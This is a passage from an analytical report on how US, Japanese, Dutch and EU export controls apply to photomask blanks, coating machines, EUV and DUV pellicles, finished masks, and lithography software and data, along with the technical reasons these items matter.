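The layers must be extremely even, because the thickness of each pair sets the wavelength that the mirror reflects best. If every pair is 1% too thick, an error of about 0.07 nm (less than the width of an atom), that wavelength shifts by about 0.135 nm. The mask then matches the scanner's mirrors less closely, and less light reaches the wafer. If the error varies across the plate, some parts of the chip pattern receive more light than others.

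Makers can measure thickness errors and correct them on the next plate. Defects are much harder to correct. The machine has to deposit 80 layers without dropping a particle on any of them, and the layers copy bumps and pits in the glass below. Shiota counted a bump 70 nm wide and only 2 nm high as a "killer" defect, although it puts the light only about 0.3 of a wavelength out of step. A repair tool cannot reach a fault underneath the mirror without damaging the mirror. A mask shop can instead shift the whole pattern slightly so that the absorber hides the fault, but this works only if there are few faults and the shop knows exactly where they are.

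The best public figures on the causes of defects date from August 2012, when SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip companies, announced the results of a two-year effort to improve its coating machine and its cleaning. Its process could make blanks with fewer than 20 defects at a sensitivity of 45 nm, according to Nanowerk (2012). One particularly good blank had eight defects at 50 nm, of which six came from the glass, one from handling and one from the coating. SEMATECH said that, in general, most defects began as flaws in the glass, which the coating then made worse, and that the coating process itself caused fewer.

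Commercial blanks must be better than this by now, since chipmakers use them in mass production, and one plate is a very small sample. Still, the result suggests that a company with a good coating machine also has to master polishing and cleaning the glass, and these steps interfere with each other. Rastegar (2018) stressed that flatness, roughness and defects depend on one another, on both faces of the plate, in *EUV Mask Substrate Readiness For Sub 10 nm HP Nodes*, a presentation from the American equipment maker Applied Materials. For example, a polishing step that makes a plate flatter may leave it rougher.

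### Controls on the coating machines

The US entry for these machines, 3B001.k, covers equipment "designed for ion beam deposition or physical vapor deposition" of the multilayer reflector of an EUV mask. Physical vapour deposition includes magnetron sputtering, so a Chinese buyer cannot avoid the control by choosing that method. The entry also covers "specially designed" components and accessories, such as an ion source that a supplier developed for one of these machines.

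The licence requirement for China also covers transfers within the country, so a Chinese company would need a US licence to pass a used machine it legally owns to another company in China.

The wording does leave some machines out:

- A machine for coating the mirrors inside a scanner or a telescope is not "for EUV masks", even if it deposits the same two materials.
- A machine that deposits only the absorber or the conductive film on the back does not make the reflector.
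- Atomic layer deposition, which grows films through chemical reactions on the surface, is not physical vapour deposition.

The machines that coat other mirrors are probably the most useful of these to a Chinese blank maker. A research institute that makes X-ray or EUV optics already needs most of the same skills, and a machine with a large enough chamber could presumably take a 6-inch plate. But the machine's defect levels would probably be far too high for production, since a telescope mirror can tolerate particles that would ruin a mask.

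The United States controlled EUV blanks for about five years before it listed the machines that coat them. Westcon-Comstor's *ECCN Categories*, a distributor's copy of the US list, includes the separate equipment entry created in October 2022, but the last item in its version of 3B001 is EUV blanks, and it has no entry for equipment that coats EUV mirrors. The October 2023 rule added one. Until then, a supplier could have sold such a machine to China without a licence, unless one was required because of the end use or the buyer.

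Japan's control on these machines took effect slightly earlier, in July 2023. Baker McKenzie (2023) places the 11 new deposition categories in Article 6(1), item 17 of METI's ordinance, under the Japanese letters *re* to *o*. A machine for coating mirrors belongs among these categories by function.

In the European Union, the relevant entry is 3B501, which also contains EUV masks and pellicles. The main supplier of coating machines, Veeco, is American, so the European wording matters less for these machines than for mask writers or repair tools.

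The United States also lists inspection tools for EUV blanks, under 3B002.c. Supplying a Chinese blank maker with either the machine that deposits the reflective coating or the one that finds defects would therefore require a licence.

### Blanks for DUV masks

Chromium blanks and phase-shift blanks for 193 nm lithography fall under 3B991.b.2.b.1 and are not listed in 3B001. The 3B991 entry covers glass, quartz or similar plates with a hard coating, such as chromium, silicon or molybdenum, if the plates are for making masks and measure more than 125 mm by 125 mm. Lasertec's *Mask Substrate* gives the usual size as 152 mm square, so normal blanks for advanced DUV masks exceed the limit. Phase-shift films usually contain molybdenum and silicon, so phase-shift blanks fit the same wording.

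The United States controls 3B991 items only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporting them requires a licence for a few countries, such as North Korea, but not for China. A US company can send DUV blanks to an ordinary Chinese mask shop without a licence, as long as no rule on end use or end users applies. 3B991 also has no quality threshold, so the same rule covers the most advanced phase-shift blank and a basic chromium plate.

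Other parts of 3B991 show how old the entry is. It still uses a line width of 2.5 micrometres, more than 60 times the width of the narrowest line an immersion scanner can print, and one of its notes exempts certain machines that were on sale before 1980. The entry identifies goods useful for making almost any kind of chip and was never meant to separate advanced blanks from ordinary ones. Officials can then attach special rules to the whole group.

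Controls elsewhere are similar, since the mask items known from the EU's 2025 update are also for EUV. Japan's lack of a control on DUV blanks matters more than the American entry, because the leading blank makers are Japanese. If those companies make their DUV blanks in Japan without controlled American inputs, 3B991 may not apply to them.

### Whether a phase-shift blank is a "mask"

A separate entry, 3B001.h, covers certain phase-shift masks for light with a wavelength below 245 nm. The entry does not mention a pattern, and a phase-shift blank already has the phase-shifting film, so an exporter might wonder whether the blank counts as a mask. If it did, the United States would require a licence for shipments to China.

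The better reading of 3B001.h is that it does not cover blanks. The US list uses "masks" and "substrate blanks" as different terms, and 3B001.q describes an EUV mask as "having" a blank. The difference was even clearer in an earlier version of 3B001.h, printed in the Federal Register (2018), which included masks "made on" a blank whose glass had very low birefringence (birefringence disturbs polarised light). In that wording, the blank is the starting material for a mask. The entry also requires that the mask be designed for use in lithography equipment, and a blank goes into a scanner only after a mask shop has patterned it.

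The purpose of mask controls supports the same reading. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security added masks for optical sensors to the list and explained that others can infer a circuit's design from its masks. An unpatterned blank reveals no design. This argument is indirect, because the Bureau was not explaining 3B001.h, and a government could also want to control phase-shift masks because of the fine patterns they print.

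The low-level entry refers to "finished masks", while 3B001.h says only "masks", so 3B001.h might cover unfinished masks too. But an "unfinished mask" would more naturally be one that a mask shop had started to pattern than a blank.

A phase-shift blank probably doesn't count as a "specially designed" component of a listed mask either, although the heading of 3B001 includes such components. Under the US definition, a component is usually exempt if an equivalent one is already in use in a product that faces only anti-terrorism controls. Phase-shift blanks are also used in masks for ordinary memory chips, which 3B001.h expressly excludes. An exporter who wants certainty can ask the Bureau for a formal classification.

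The same 2020 rule removed the birefringence condition from 3B001.h, leaving only the condition on the wavelength of the light. Since then, the entries for DUV masks have included no criterion for glass quality.

### Glass, polishing tools and sputtering targets

Controls get weaker further up the supply chain. Shin-Etsu makes the synthetic quartz plates that go into 193 nm blanks. Its catalogue, Shin-Etsu (2015), lists a standard flatness of 0.5 micrometres and a special grade of 0.1 micrometres. Surface roughness is at most 0.2 nm over a square micrometre. Making such a plate takes great skill, but even the special grade's 100 nm flatness is more than three times the 30 nm allowed by the strictest EUV specification.

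An uncoated quartz plate does not meet 3B991.b.2.b.1, which requires a hard coating. No US control refers to SEMI's *Specification for Hard Surface Photomask Substrates* (2008), the conventional-mask equivalent of P37. An uncoated plate could still be listed, mainly under 6C004, the US entry for optical materials, which includes glass with extremely low levels of hydroxyl and metals and a very even refractive index. Some special grades of fused silica could meet those limits, so a supplier has to check the composition before treating a plate as unlisted.

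Low-expansion glass for EUV is harder to classify. Corning's version is a mixture of silica and titanium dioxide, so it is unlikely to meet the limit on metals in 6C004. Without a mirror, it does not meet 3B001.j either. The Bureau's 2018 explanation described both the plate and the coated blank as critical, but the entry covers only the coated blank. A block of raw glass is probably unlisted. However, a plate that a supplier has cut and polished to P37 has almost no use except in an EUV blank, and officials could reasonably call it a specially designed component of one. The exemption that helps a phase-shift blank would be less likely to apply, because there is no large market for unlisted EUV blanks.

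Neither 3B001 nor 3B991 lists polishing machines for mask plates by name. The surface-finishing paragraph of 3B991 and the cleaning paragraph of 3B001, 3B001.p, both cover machines for semiconductor wafers. 2B002 covers some computer-controlled machines that finish non-spherical optical surfaces by removing material from selected spots, for example with a particle beam or a fluid that stiffens in a magnetic field. A blank maker could use such a machine to correct high spots on a plate. These entries do not cover ordinary polishing and cleaning machines for mask plates, even though SEMATECH traced most defects to the glass.

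The US list also omits machines that put chromium or phase-shift films on quartz. The mask paragraphs of 3B991 cover equipment for writing, altering and inspecting masks, but not for coating blanks. The entry's paragraph on sputtering equipment describes machines that handle wafers. A Chinese company that wants to make its own DUV blanks can therefore usually buy the quartz, polishing machines and coating machines without a licence under the list.

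Sputtering targets have no entry of their own either. Molybdenum and silicon targets have many industrial uses, so controlling all of them would affect display makers and solar companies far more than blank makers. An unusual target designed for one EUV coating machine might count as a component or accessory under 3B001.k, but a standard one almost certainly would not.

Know-how is an exception to this pattern, because a related US entry, 3E001, controls technology for making the products in 3B001, which include EUV blanks. The entry applies to information that is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the controlled characteristics. Instructions for polishing low-expansion glass to the P37 flatness limit could qualify, although the polishing machine may need no licence. This may be the more important control for EUV blanks, since AGC's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUV) Mask Blanks*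 credits its blanks' flatness and low defect levels to doing every step in-house, and a competitor would have to learn how to make all the steps work together. But an engineer who changes jobs can take much of that knowledge along without sending any documents abroad, and officials will find that harder to detect than the shipment of a machine.

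## Pellicles and the equipment that makes them

The United States, Japan and the European Union all list pellicles for EUV masks, but their known entries do not cover pellicles for DUV masks. The United States and Japan also list by name the machines that make EUV pellicles, while the Netherlands did so for only about a year. China has no commercial EUV scanners, so for now the controls mainly keep Chinese companies from studying a product they cannot yet use in production.

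### Why the membrane is hard to make

A DUV pellicle is a polymer film, usually a little under a micrometre thick, stretched over a metal frame that the mask shop glues to the mask. It passes more than 99% of 193 nm light. No solid is anywhere near that transparent at 13.5 nm, so an EUV pellicle has to be far thinner. The share of light that gets through a film in one pass is roughly

T = e^(−d/L)

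where d is the film's thickness and L is the depth at which about 37% of the light remains. Silicon is one of the least absorbing solids at this wavelength, with an L of about 590 nm. A silicon film 50 nm thick therefore passes about 92% of the light once and 84% after both passes. At 800 nm, a typical thickness for a DUV pellicle, the same material would leave only 7% after both passes.

The film also has to span about 11 by 14 cm without support in the middle. A sheet of kitchen foil with the same proportions would stretch more than 40 metres between its supports. The film must survive air being pumped out of the scanner and the mask's rapid back-and-forth movement during exposure.

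The lost light slows a scanner only while it is exposing wafers. Suppose exposure takes 60% of its time, and moving and aligning the wafers takes the rest. A pellicle that transmits 90% of the light leaves 81% after two passes, which makes exposures 23% longer and reduces the number of wafers processed per hour by about 12%. A 94% pellicle leaves 88% of the light after two passes and reduces throughput by about 7%.

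Most of the light that the film does not transmit turns into heat. The scanner operates at very low pressure, with little gas to carry the heat away, so the film has to radiate most of it. Very thin films radiate poorly and can reach several hundred degrees. Makers can add a coating that radiates better, such as ruthenium, but the coating also absorbs some light. When the light source doubles in power, the absolute temperature of a film that cools only by radiation rises by about 19%, so a film that ran at 630 °C would run at about 800 °C. An increase in scanner power can therefore make an existing pellicle obsolete.

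### Silicon and carbon-nanotube films

To make a silicon-based pellicle, a manufacturer deposits the film on a silicon wafer and then etches through the wafer from the back, leaving the film stretched across a window. ASML developed the early versions, which transmitted a little over 80% of the light in a single pass. Later films that combine silicon with metals transmit about 90%. Mitsui Chemicals began commercial production in May 2021 at its Iwakuni-Ohtake works in Japan, using ASML's design and technology under licence (Mitsui Chemicals, 2021).

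The main alternative is a mesh of carbon nanotubes, which are hollow threads of carbon a few nanometres wide. Most of the mesh is empty space, so it lets more light through. Films meant for production pass about 94% or more, and developers want them to work at source powers of around 1,000 watts. Carbon also withstands heat well. However, scanners use hydrogen to keep their mirrors clean, and EUV light turns some of it into a reactive plasma that erodes the tubes. A protective coating slows the damage but absorbs some light, which offsets part of the mesh's advantage.

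Nanotube pellicles are moving from the laboratory into production. In December 2023, Mitsui Chemicals (2023) and the Belgian research centre imec announced a partnership to bring them into high-power scanners in 2025 or 2026. Mitsui decided in May 2024 to build a plant for them. According to Bailey, in *Mitsui Chemicals to set up mass-production facilities for CNT pellicles*, the company planned a capacity of 5,000 sheets a year and expected to finish the plant in December 2025. But in 2026 Mitsui was still describing a project to develop pellicles that combine durability with high transmittance under high-power EUV light. This suggests that even the leading supplier had more work to do on combining the two.

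### Where the lists agree and where they differ

| Jurisdiction | EUV pellicles | Equipment for making them |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Listed since 23 July 2023 | Listed since 23 July 2023 |
| Netherlands | 3B001.l from 1 September 2023; 3B801.l from 7 September 2024; EU entry since 15 November 2025 | 3B001.m from 1 September 2023 to 6 September 2024 |
| United States | 3B001.l since 17 November 2023 | 3B001.m since 17 November 2023 |
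| European Union | 3B501.m since 15 November 2025 | No entry named in the 2025 update; unclear since the update of 20 November 2026 |

Any of these jurisdictions that lists the equipment also lists the pellicle. The codes are easy to confuse because the letter m refers to the pellicle in the EU and to the equipment in the United States.

The American entry for pellicles in the eCFR reads only "'EUV' pellicles". Like the entry for EUV blanks, it sets no quality threshold, so even a poor experimental film needs a licence for China. The United States also excludes pellicles from its exception for shipments worth up to $500, so an American supplier cannot use that exception to send a Chinese laboratory a cheap sample.

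Entry 3B001.m covers equipment "for manufacturing" EUV pellicles, whereas the neighbouring entries for machines that coat EUV mirrors or process EUV resist cover equipment "designed for" those jobs. A reactor that makes nanotube membranes to fit an EUV mask clearly qualifies. An ordinary etching machine that a pellicle maker would use to remove the silicon behind a film is a harder case. Read literally, the entry might cover the machine if the seller knows what it will be used for. But control lists normally describe the product itself, and a general-purpose etcher does not change with the buyer.

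The Dutch list has changed the most. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, 2023) had six equipment entries, one of them for pellicle films and another for the machines that make them. Its replacement, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024), kept the films under a new code but had no entry for the machines. The ministry said it changed the codes to avoid overlap with EU codes, but gave no reason for dropping the machines.

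The 2024 list still covered the technology needed to develop or produce EUV pellicles. A Dutch company could therefore need a licence to send instructions for making a pellicle, but not to export the machine that makes it. This makes some sense because the most valuable Dutch asset in this field is probably ASML's know-how, which Mitsui used to start production. The version in force from April 2025 kept this arrangement.

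The EU then took over the control. A conversion table in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) moves Dutch licences for EUV pellicles to EU code 3B501.m and licences for the related technology to 3E001. The remaining Dutch national list mentions neither pellicles nor the machines that make them. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* describes the new EU entry as covering pellicles "specially designed" for EUV lithography, and it lists no entry for pellicle-making equipment.

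A second EU update, Regulation 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026 and may have closed this gap. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from an export control software vendor, says that 3B501 now includes additional equipment "for EUV masks". That phrase could describe machines that coat EUV mirrors, machines that make pellicles, or both. At least one European company, Canatu of Finland, sells reactors that make nanotube membranes for EUV pellicles. If the update left such reactors out, exporting one from the EU would need a licence only under a member state's national list or a rule on end use.

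Japan's entries probably matter most in practice because Mitsui makes its pellicles there. Baker McKenzie's *Japan announces amendment of export control regulations on additional semiconductor-related items* (2023) counts four new lithography categories, in item 17, letters *ru* to *wa*, and item 17-2 of METI's ordinance. Pellicles and the machines that make them almost certainly fall into these categories, since the other groups cover cleaning, deposition, annealing, etching and inspection. Because Japan's rule covers every destination, METI can see where Mitsui's pellicles go even when the buyer is in Taiwan or the United States. Officials could realistically track them because volumes are small, with one of the main plants designed to make 5,000 sheets a year.

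Wassenaar members have not agreed on an entry for EUV pellicles or the machines that make them, so membership does not oblige South Korea, the other main source, to control them. Whether S&S Tech or FST needs a licence to sell to China depends on South Korean law and on American rules for foreign-made goods.

### Membranes, frames, adhesives and mounting tools

A supplier cannot avoid the American control on EUV pellicles by shipping the membrane and frame separately, because 3B001 also covers "specially designed" components. An EUV frame has little use except in an EUV pellicle. The same provision covers spare parts developed for a listed pellicle-making machine.

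Pellicle adhesives are probably unlisted. They must release very little gas in a vacuum, but many industries use glues of this kind, and glue is a material rather than a component in the usual sense. Silicon wafers and the ordinary chemicals for growing nanotubes are probably unlisted too, at least under the entries for pellicles.

Mounting tools fall under the low-level American entry 3B991, which covers equipment or holders for "adding pellicles to remove defects". It also covers certain automated machines for inspecting pellicles, if they can resolve details of 0.25 micrometres or finer and meet a requirement for positioning accuracy. That entry alone does not require a licence to export either kind of equipment to China. An exporter of a mounting tool built only for EUV pellicles would need to take more care, because officials might classify it as a specially designed accessory of a listed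 pellicle. Once the pellicle is on an EUV mask, the United States treats the two together as a mask, which it controls more strictly.

DUV pellicles do not appear in 3B001. A DUV pellicle might count as a component of an ordinary mask under 3B991, or it might not be on the list at all, but either way the list does not require a licence for China. Some of the masks it protects are themselves listed, but the pellicle is probably not a specially designed component of those masks, because the same kind of pellicle also fits masks that face only anti-terrorism controls. The same reasoning applies to phase-shift blanks. The American list does not name machines that make DUV pellicles. The European and Dutch entries for pellicles are also limited to EUV, as are the Japanese categories.

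DUV pellicles are the ones Chinese chip factories need today. Multi-patterning increases the number they need, since a layer printed with four masks needs four pellicles. Years of exposure to 193 nm light also degrade the film, and the mask shop then has to clean the mask and mount a new pellicle. A control on DUV pellicles would therefore affect Chinese production much sooner than the existing controls. It would also affect factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances, because they use much the same pellicles.

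### How much the control can achieve

When the United States listed EUV pellicles, the Bureau of Industry and Security called both masks and pellicles critical components for EUV lithography. Masks clearly are critical, but pellicles are less so, since many early EUV chips were made using masks without them. Chipmakers were already using EUV in mass production before May 2021, when Mitsui announced that it was the first pellicle manufacturer to start commercial production, although ASML had supplied some films by then.

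Going without a pellicle lowers the yield, especially for large chips. Suppose a harmful particle lands on a bare mask once every 5,000 wafers, and the factory checks for one every 500 wafers. On average, it will print 250 wafers with the defect before finding the particle, or 5% of the total. If one large chip fills the whole exposure area, the particle spoils every chip on those wafers. Over ten EUV layers with the same risk, only about 60% of the chips would escape damage. If the exposure area instead holds eight small chips, the particle spoils only one in eight, and about 94% escape.

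These figures are invented, and a factory can limit its losses by checking more often or by stripping the resist and printing the layer again before etching. But the figures show why pellicles matter more for large AI processors than for phone chips. They also show the control's limit, since a country with EUV scanners but no pellicles could still make advanced chips, including large ones, if it was willing to throw many of them away. A government that cares more about supply than profit might accept that.

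The control can do more to slow a Chinese developer's preparation. A company that could buy a finished pellicle could measure its layers, study how the frame handles pressure changes and copy what works. Buying a production machine would save it even more time. Without either, the developer has to work from scientific papers, patents and its own experiments.

Little is publicly known about Chinese progress on EUV pellicles. None of the established suppliers is Chinese, and there is no good public evidence that a Chinese company has made a pellicle fit for mass production. China does have relevant skills in carbon nanotubes. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing drew continuous threads from them in 2002, and a Chinese manufacturer later used nanotube films in phone touch screens. But a touch-screen film rests on a solid backing and stays cool, so this work leaves the hardest parts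 of making a pellicle unsolved, because a pellicle has to withstand heat without a backing.

Testing is probably a bigger obstacle for Chinese laboratories than obtaining materials. They can use a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright light, to measure how much EUV light a film transmits, and no export control on pellicles prevents this. But to learn whether the film will last for thousands of wafers, they need a powerful EUV source, hydrogen at the right pressure and a stage that moves like a scanner's. A Chinese EUV scanner programme would eventually provide all three, and pellicle development could then speed up without imported pellicles.

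## Finished masks, mask data and mask software

A finished mask can print only one layer of one chip, so whether it needs an export licence often depends on the chip. The US list covers some finished masks in four paragraphs of 3B001 and most others in the low-level entry 3B991. Wassenaar members have agreed on 3B001.g, .h and .i, so Japan, South Korea and the EU states have undertaken to control the same products. The United States added the fourth, 3B001.q, for EUV masks, without waiting for Wassenaar members to agree.

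| US entry | What it covers | Does the list alone require a licence for China? |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.g | Masks for chips listed in 3A001 | Yes |
| 3B001.h | Phase-shift masks for light below 245 nm, except those for most memory chips | Yes |
| 3B001.i | Imprint templates for chips listed in 3A001 | Yes |
| 3B001.q | EUV masks for other chips | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| 3B991.b.2.a | Most other finished masks, and designs for them | No |

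### Masks and templates for listed chips

Most chips in 3A001 are specialised, with military, space or telecommunications uses. They include radiation-hardened chips, fast converters between analogue and digital signals, microwave amplifiers, and programmable chips with more than 700 digital inputs and outputs. 3B001.g covers masks for all of them, however coarse the pattern. A simple mask for a radiation-hardened chip made on a twenty-year-old process therefore needs a licence for export to China.

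The United States lists AI processors mostly in 3A090 rather than 3A001, along with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. In the eCFR, 3B001.g refers only to 3A001, so it does not cover a mask for an AI processor unless the chip also meets a description in 3A001. 3B001.g probably omits 3A090 because its text comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, while 3A090 is an American addition.

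3A001 also covers custom chips of unknown function if they have more than 1,500 terminals, run above 3 GHz or have a typical gate delay below 0.02 nanoseconds. This rule depends on what the chip's manufacturer knows, but a mask shop that doesn't know what a large chip is for has good reason to ask.

3B001.i applies the same chip test to imprint templates. Imprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into soft resist instead of projecting an image, so the template carries the pattern at full size rather than four times larger. Chipmakers have been most interested in using it for flash memory, which is usually outside 3A001, so 3B001.i would not cover those templates. 3B991 might not cover them either, because its note on masks lists electron-beam, X-ray, ultraviolet and visible-light lithography but not imprint.

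### A phase-shift mask for logic and one for memory

Suppose a mask shop makes two similar phase-shift masks for a 193 nm immersion scanner, one for a phone processor and one for an ordinary DRAM chip, the main type of computer memory. Neither chip is listed in 3A001.

For the phone processor, the exporter first rules out 3B001.g, because the chip is not listed. The mask has a phase-shift layer and works at 193 nm, which is below 245 nm, so it meets 3B001.h. The memory exception does not apply because the chip as a whole is not a memory device, even though it contains some memory. The mask therefore needs a licence to be exported to China.

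The DRAM mask has the same kind of layer and works at the same wavelength, but a note to 3B001.h excludes masks for making memory devices that 3A001 does not control. The mask therefore falls under 3B991, and the list alone does not require a licence for China.

Small changes to the example give different results:

| Mask | US entry | Licence for China under the list? |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nm phase-shift, phone processor | 3B001.h | Yes |
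| 193 nm phase-shift, ordinary DRAM | 3B991.b.2.a | No |
| 193 nm phase-shift, radiation-hardened memory | 3B001.g | Yes |
| 193 nm chromium only, phone processor | 3B991.b.2.a | No |
| 248 nm phase-shift, phone processor | 3B991.b.2.a | No |

The last line shows that the 245 nm limit excludes masks for older scanners, which use 248 nm light, and includes those for 193 nm scanners. Some phase-shift masks have no separate phase-shift layer, because the mask shop etches grooves into the quartz instead. An exporter could argue that these masks fall outside 3B001.h, though they do the same job.

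The memory exception refers to 3A001 and not 3A090, so it also seems to exempt phase-shift masks for the DRAM in the high-bandwidth memory used for AI. The United States controls that memory as a finished product, but its control list does not require a licence to send China the DUV masks used to make it. The end-use rules may still require one.

### The gap that 3B001.q closed

Before September 2024, the United States required a licence to send China an EUV blank, but often not the EUV mask made from it. Once a mask shop had patterned the blank, it was no longer a blank under 3B001.j. If the chip was not in 3A001, 3B001.g did not apply. An ordinary EUV mask also has an absorber and no phase-shift layer, so 3B001.h did not apply either. That left 3B991, which requires no licence for China. (Some newer EUV masks have absorbers that also shift the phase of the light, and 3B001.h would have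 covered those for logic chips.)

3B001.q covers EUV masks for any type of integrated circuit, unless 3B001.g already covers them. It has no exception for memory, which matters because the leading DRAM makers use EUV. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this control and the one on pellicles briefly, saying that both items are critical for EUV lithography.

The phrase "designed for integrated circuits" may leave a small gap in 3B001.q. A developer of EUV scanners might first need a mask with only test lines, to measure how finely the machine can print. An exporter could argue that the control does not cover such a mask because it is not for any particular chip. Officials could answer that the test lines serve the production of integrated circuits.

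The Bureau also added a note, which it called a clarification, that a mask with a mounted pellicle counts as a mask. Mask shops usually mount the pellicle before shipping, and a pellicle alone needs a US licence for far fewer countries than an EUV mask does. Without the note, an exporter might have classified a mask with a mounted pellicle as a pellicle, or as neither, and sent it to Singapore without a licence.

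### Software that corrects the pattern

Computational lithography software distorts the mask pattern so that the printed result is close to what the designer wanted. This is needed because light spreads as it passes through small openings. If the mask carried an exact enlarged copy of the chip layout, corners would print rounded, line ends would print short, and line widths would vary with the distance to neighbouring lines.

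Without correction, even a perfectly written mask would print the wrong shapes, so the software simulates the image that a mask shape would print, compares it with the intended shape, moves the edges of the pattern and simulates again. It may also add thin bars, too small to print, that improve the lines beside them. It then checks that the result still works when the focus or exposure drifts slightly. In EUV, light hits the mask at an angle, so the software must also correct for the absorber's shadows, which differ between horizontal and vertical lines.

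3D003 covers such software if it is "specially designed" for developing patterns on EUV masks. Wassenaar members agreed on this entry in 2019. Exporting the software requires a US licence for every country except Canada, but an exception for technology and software lets exporters supply most allies without one. China does not qualify for the exception.

A related entry, 3D001, covers software for developing or producing EUV masks and requires a licence for every country. A pattern-correction program could arguably fall under both 3D001 and 3D003. The more specific entry, 3D003, seems the better fit, but the choice matters to an American software company with customers in allied countries.

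Equivalent DUV software is also on the US list, under 3D993.c. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) created that entry in December 2024. It is worded more broadly than 3D003, since it covers software "designed or modified" for developing or producing patterns on DUV masks and sets no limit on line width. 3D993.b covers design software for chips that use multi-patterning. Both entries are subject to a special regional stability control instead of the ordinary country chart, and to further rules on end use and end users.

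The control on DUV software is American, so other Wassenaar members have no duty to match it. That matters less than it would for blanks or mask writers, because much of the leading software comes from American companies or the American units of European ones. The DUV software control is also the most relevant to Chinese factories today, since they depend on DUV. But a Chinese company that already has a working copy of the software can keep using it, at least until it needs a new licence key or a model for a new process.

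### Pattern files and manufacturing know-how

A chip designer usually delivers the layout as a file in GDSII or OASIS, two standard formats for the shapes on each layer. Engineers correct the shapes, then convert them into instructions for the mask writer. Sending the file abroad counts as an export, just as shipping the mask does.

Under US rules, a mask data file can count as technology for making the chip. 3E001 covers technology for chips in both 3A001 and 3A090, so the layout of an AI processor can need a licence for China. The DUV masks made from that layout do not fall under 3B001.g, so the data can be controlled more strictly than the masks. For ordinary chips, 3B991.b.2.a covers both masks and "designs" for them, and requires no licence for China.

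The type of transistor in a chip does not determine whether its layout file is controlled. When the United States listed technology for gate-all-around transistors under 3E905, the Bureau explained that the entry covers factory processes, not the layout file. A GDSII file for a phone chip with these transistors is therefore outside 3E905, while one for an AI processor with older transistors can fall under 3E001.

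The 2024 package also addressed software for the reverse process, in which a company removes a chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and rebuilds the layout from the images. 3D907 covers software that extracts layout data from the images, aligns the layers and produces a multi-layer file. Exporting this software to any country requires a licence unless an exception applies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) asked whether 3D907 included software that recovers only part of the layout, which matters in practice because a competitor may want to copy only one block of a chip.

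Mask-making know-how also falls under 3E001 if it is for masks in 3B001. For example, an American company with a recipe for etching phase-shift layers needs a licence to send it to a Chinese mask shop if the recipe is necessary for making 3B001.h masks. The company needs the licence even if the shop promises to make only memory masks, because US rules control such technology even when the recipient uses it for a less sensitive product. A finished memory mask can therefore go to China more freely than the instructions for making it.

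### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association sent its comments on the 2024 rule on 5 November 2024. Both of its objections to the control on EUV masks were to the worldwide licence requirement, and it did not ask the Bureau to make sales to China easier.

The Association first argued that EUV masks should face the same requirements as other EUV items, such as machines that coat EUV mirrors and inspection tools for EUV masks. Those other items need a licence only for China and a few other countries. The Association also put EUV blanks in this group, but they need a licence for more countries. The Bureau already presumed that it would approve exports of EUV masks to close allies, so the applications created work without changing the outcome. The Association added that the Bureau would still control later shipments if it dropped the requirement, because American masks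 remain under US rules when someone re-exports them from an allied country.

The worldwide requirement burdens companies with factories in several countries. Intel, for example, makes masks in the United States and has an EUV factory in Ireland, which was not among the countries exempt for EUV masks in December 2024. But the Association also acknowledged that the requirement was worldwide because License Exception IEC would otherwise offer allies no reward for matching the control.

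The second objection was that the rules are inconsistent, because they are lighter for masks for the supposedly more sensitive chips. An EUV mask for a chip outside 3A001 falls under 3B001.q and needs a licence for every country, whereas one for a chip in 3A001 falls under 3B001.g and does not.

This objection is right about the wording, and the difference also applies to China. An application to send China a 3B001.q mask faces a presumption of denial, while one for a 3B001.g mask falls under the ordinary policy, which generally favours civil users. The Association's premise is weaker for AI. The most important AI processors are usually in 3A090, not 3A001, so their EUV masks fall under 3B001.q and get the stricter treatment. The Association wanted the Bureau to relax 3B001.q, but the Bureau could also remove the inconsistency by applying the stricter rule to every EUV mask.

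The Bureau had adopted neither request by August 2026. The list still imposed a worldwide licence requirement on 3B001.q masks and still left EUV masks for 3A001 chips under 3B001.g. However, the table in 3E001 no longer included the separate worldwide requirement for EUV mask technology. This change makes little difference outside Canada, because the ordinary licence requirement for such technology already covers every other country.

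### Ordering masks from abroad

A Chinese company can lawfully order many masks from a foreign mask shop, including some for advanced chips. Much depends on where the chips are made. If a Chinese designer has its chips made in Taiwan, the masks normally go straight to the Taiwanese factory, so the sensitive export is the pattern file.

If the chip is an AI processor in 3A090, US rules can require a licence to send its technology from China to any other country. This applies only if the design file is subject to US jurisdiction, which it may be if the designer used American software. *General Prohibition No. 3*, guidance from 2020 on certain companies on the US Entity List, already counted a semiconductor design as a foreign-produced item. A US rule could therefore stop a mask order before production begins.

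A factory in China can order a finished 193 nm phase-shift mask for a logic chip from Japan, Europe or the United States if the supplier's government grants a licence. For a DRAM mask or a chromium mask for an ordinary chip, the supplier usually needs no licence under the list. The United States would almost certainly refuse a licence for an EUV mask, and the factory would have no commercial scanner to use it in.

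Refusing a licence for one mask can hold up a whole chip. Even if many masks in the set are unlisted, the factory still needs the phase-shift mask for every layer that uses one. Delay can do similar damage, since a customer who has to wait several weeks for a licence could go to a Chinese mask shop instead, even if officials would eventually have approved the sale.

Whether a mask needs an export licence can depend more on the buyer than on the mask. If the buyer is on the Entity List, an American mask shop generally needs a licence to send it anything under US jurisdiction, including an ordinary chromium mask. In December 2024 the United States added 140 organisations to the list (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). Some received a "footnote 5" designation, which extends US licence requirements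 to certain foreign-made goods.

A Japanese or European shop then has to work out whether its masks are among those goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* can cover a product if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. An American inspection machine might bring a foreign mask shop within this test. The exporter must then check the product's classification, destination, use and buyer.

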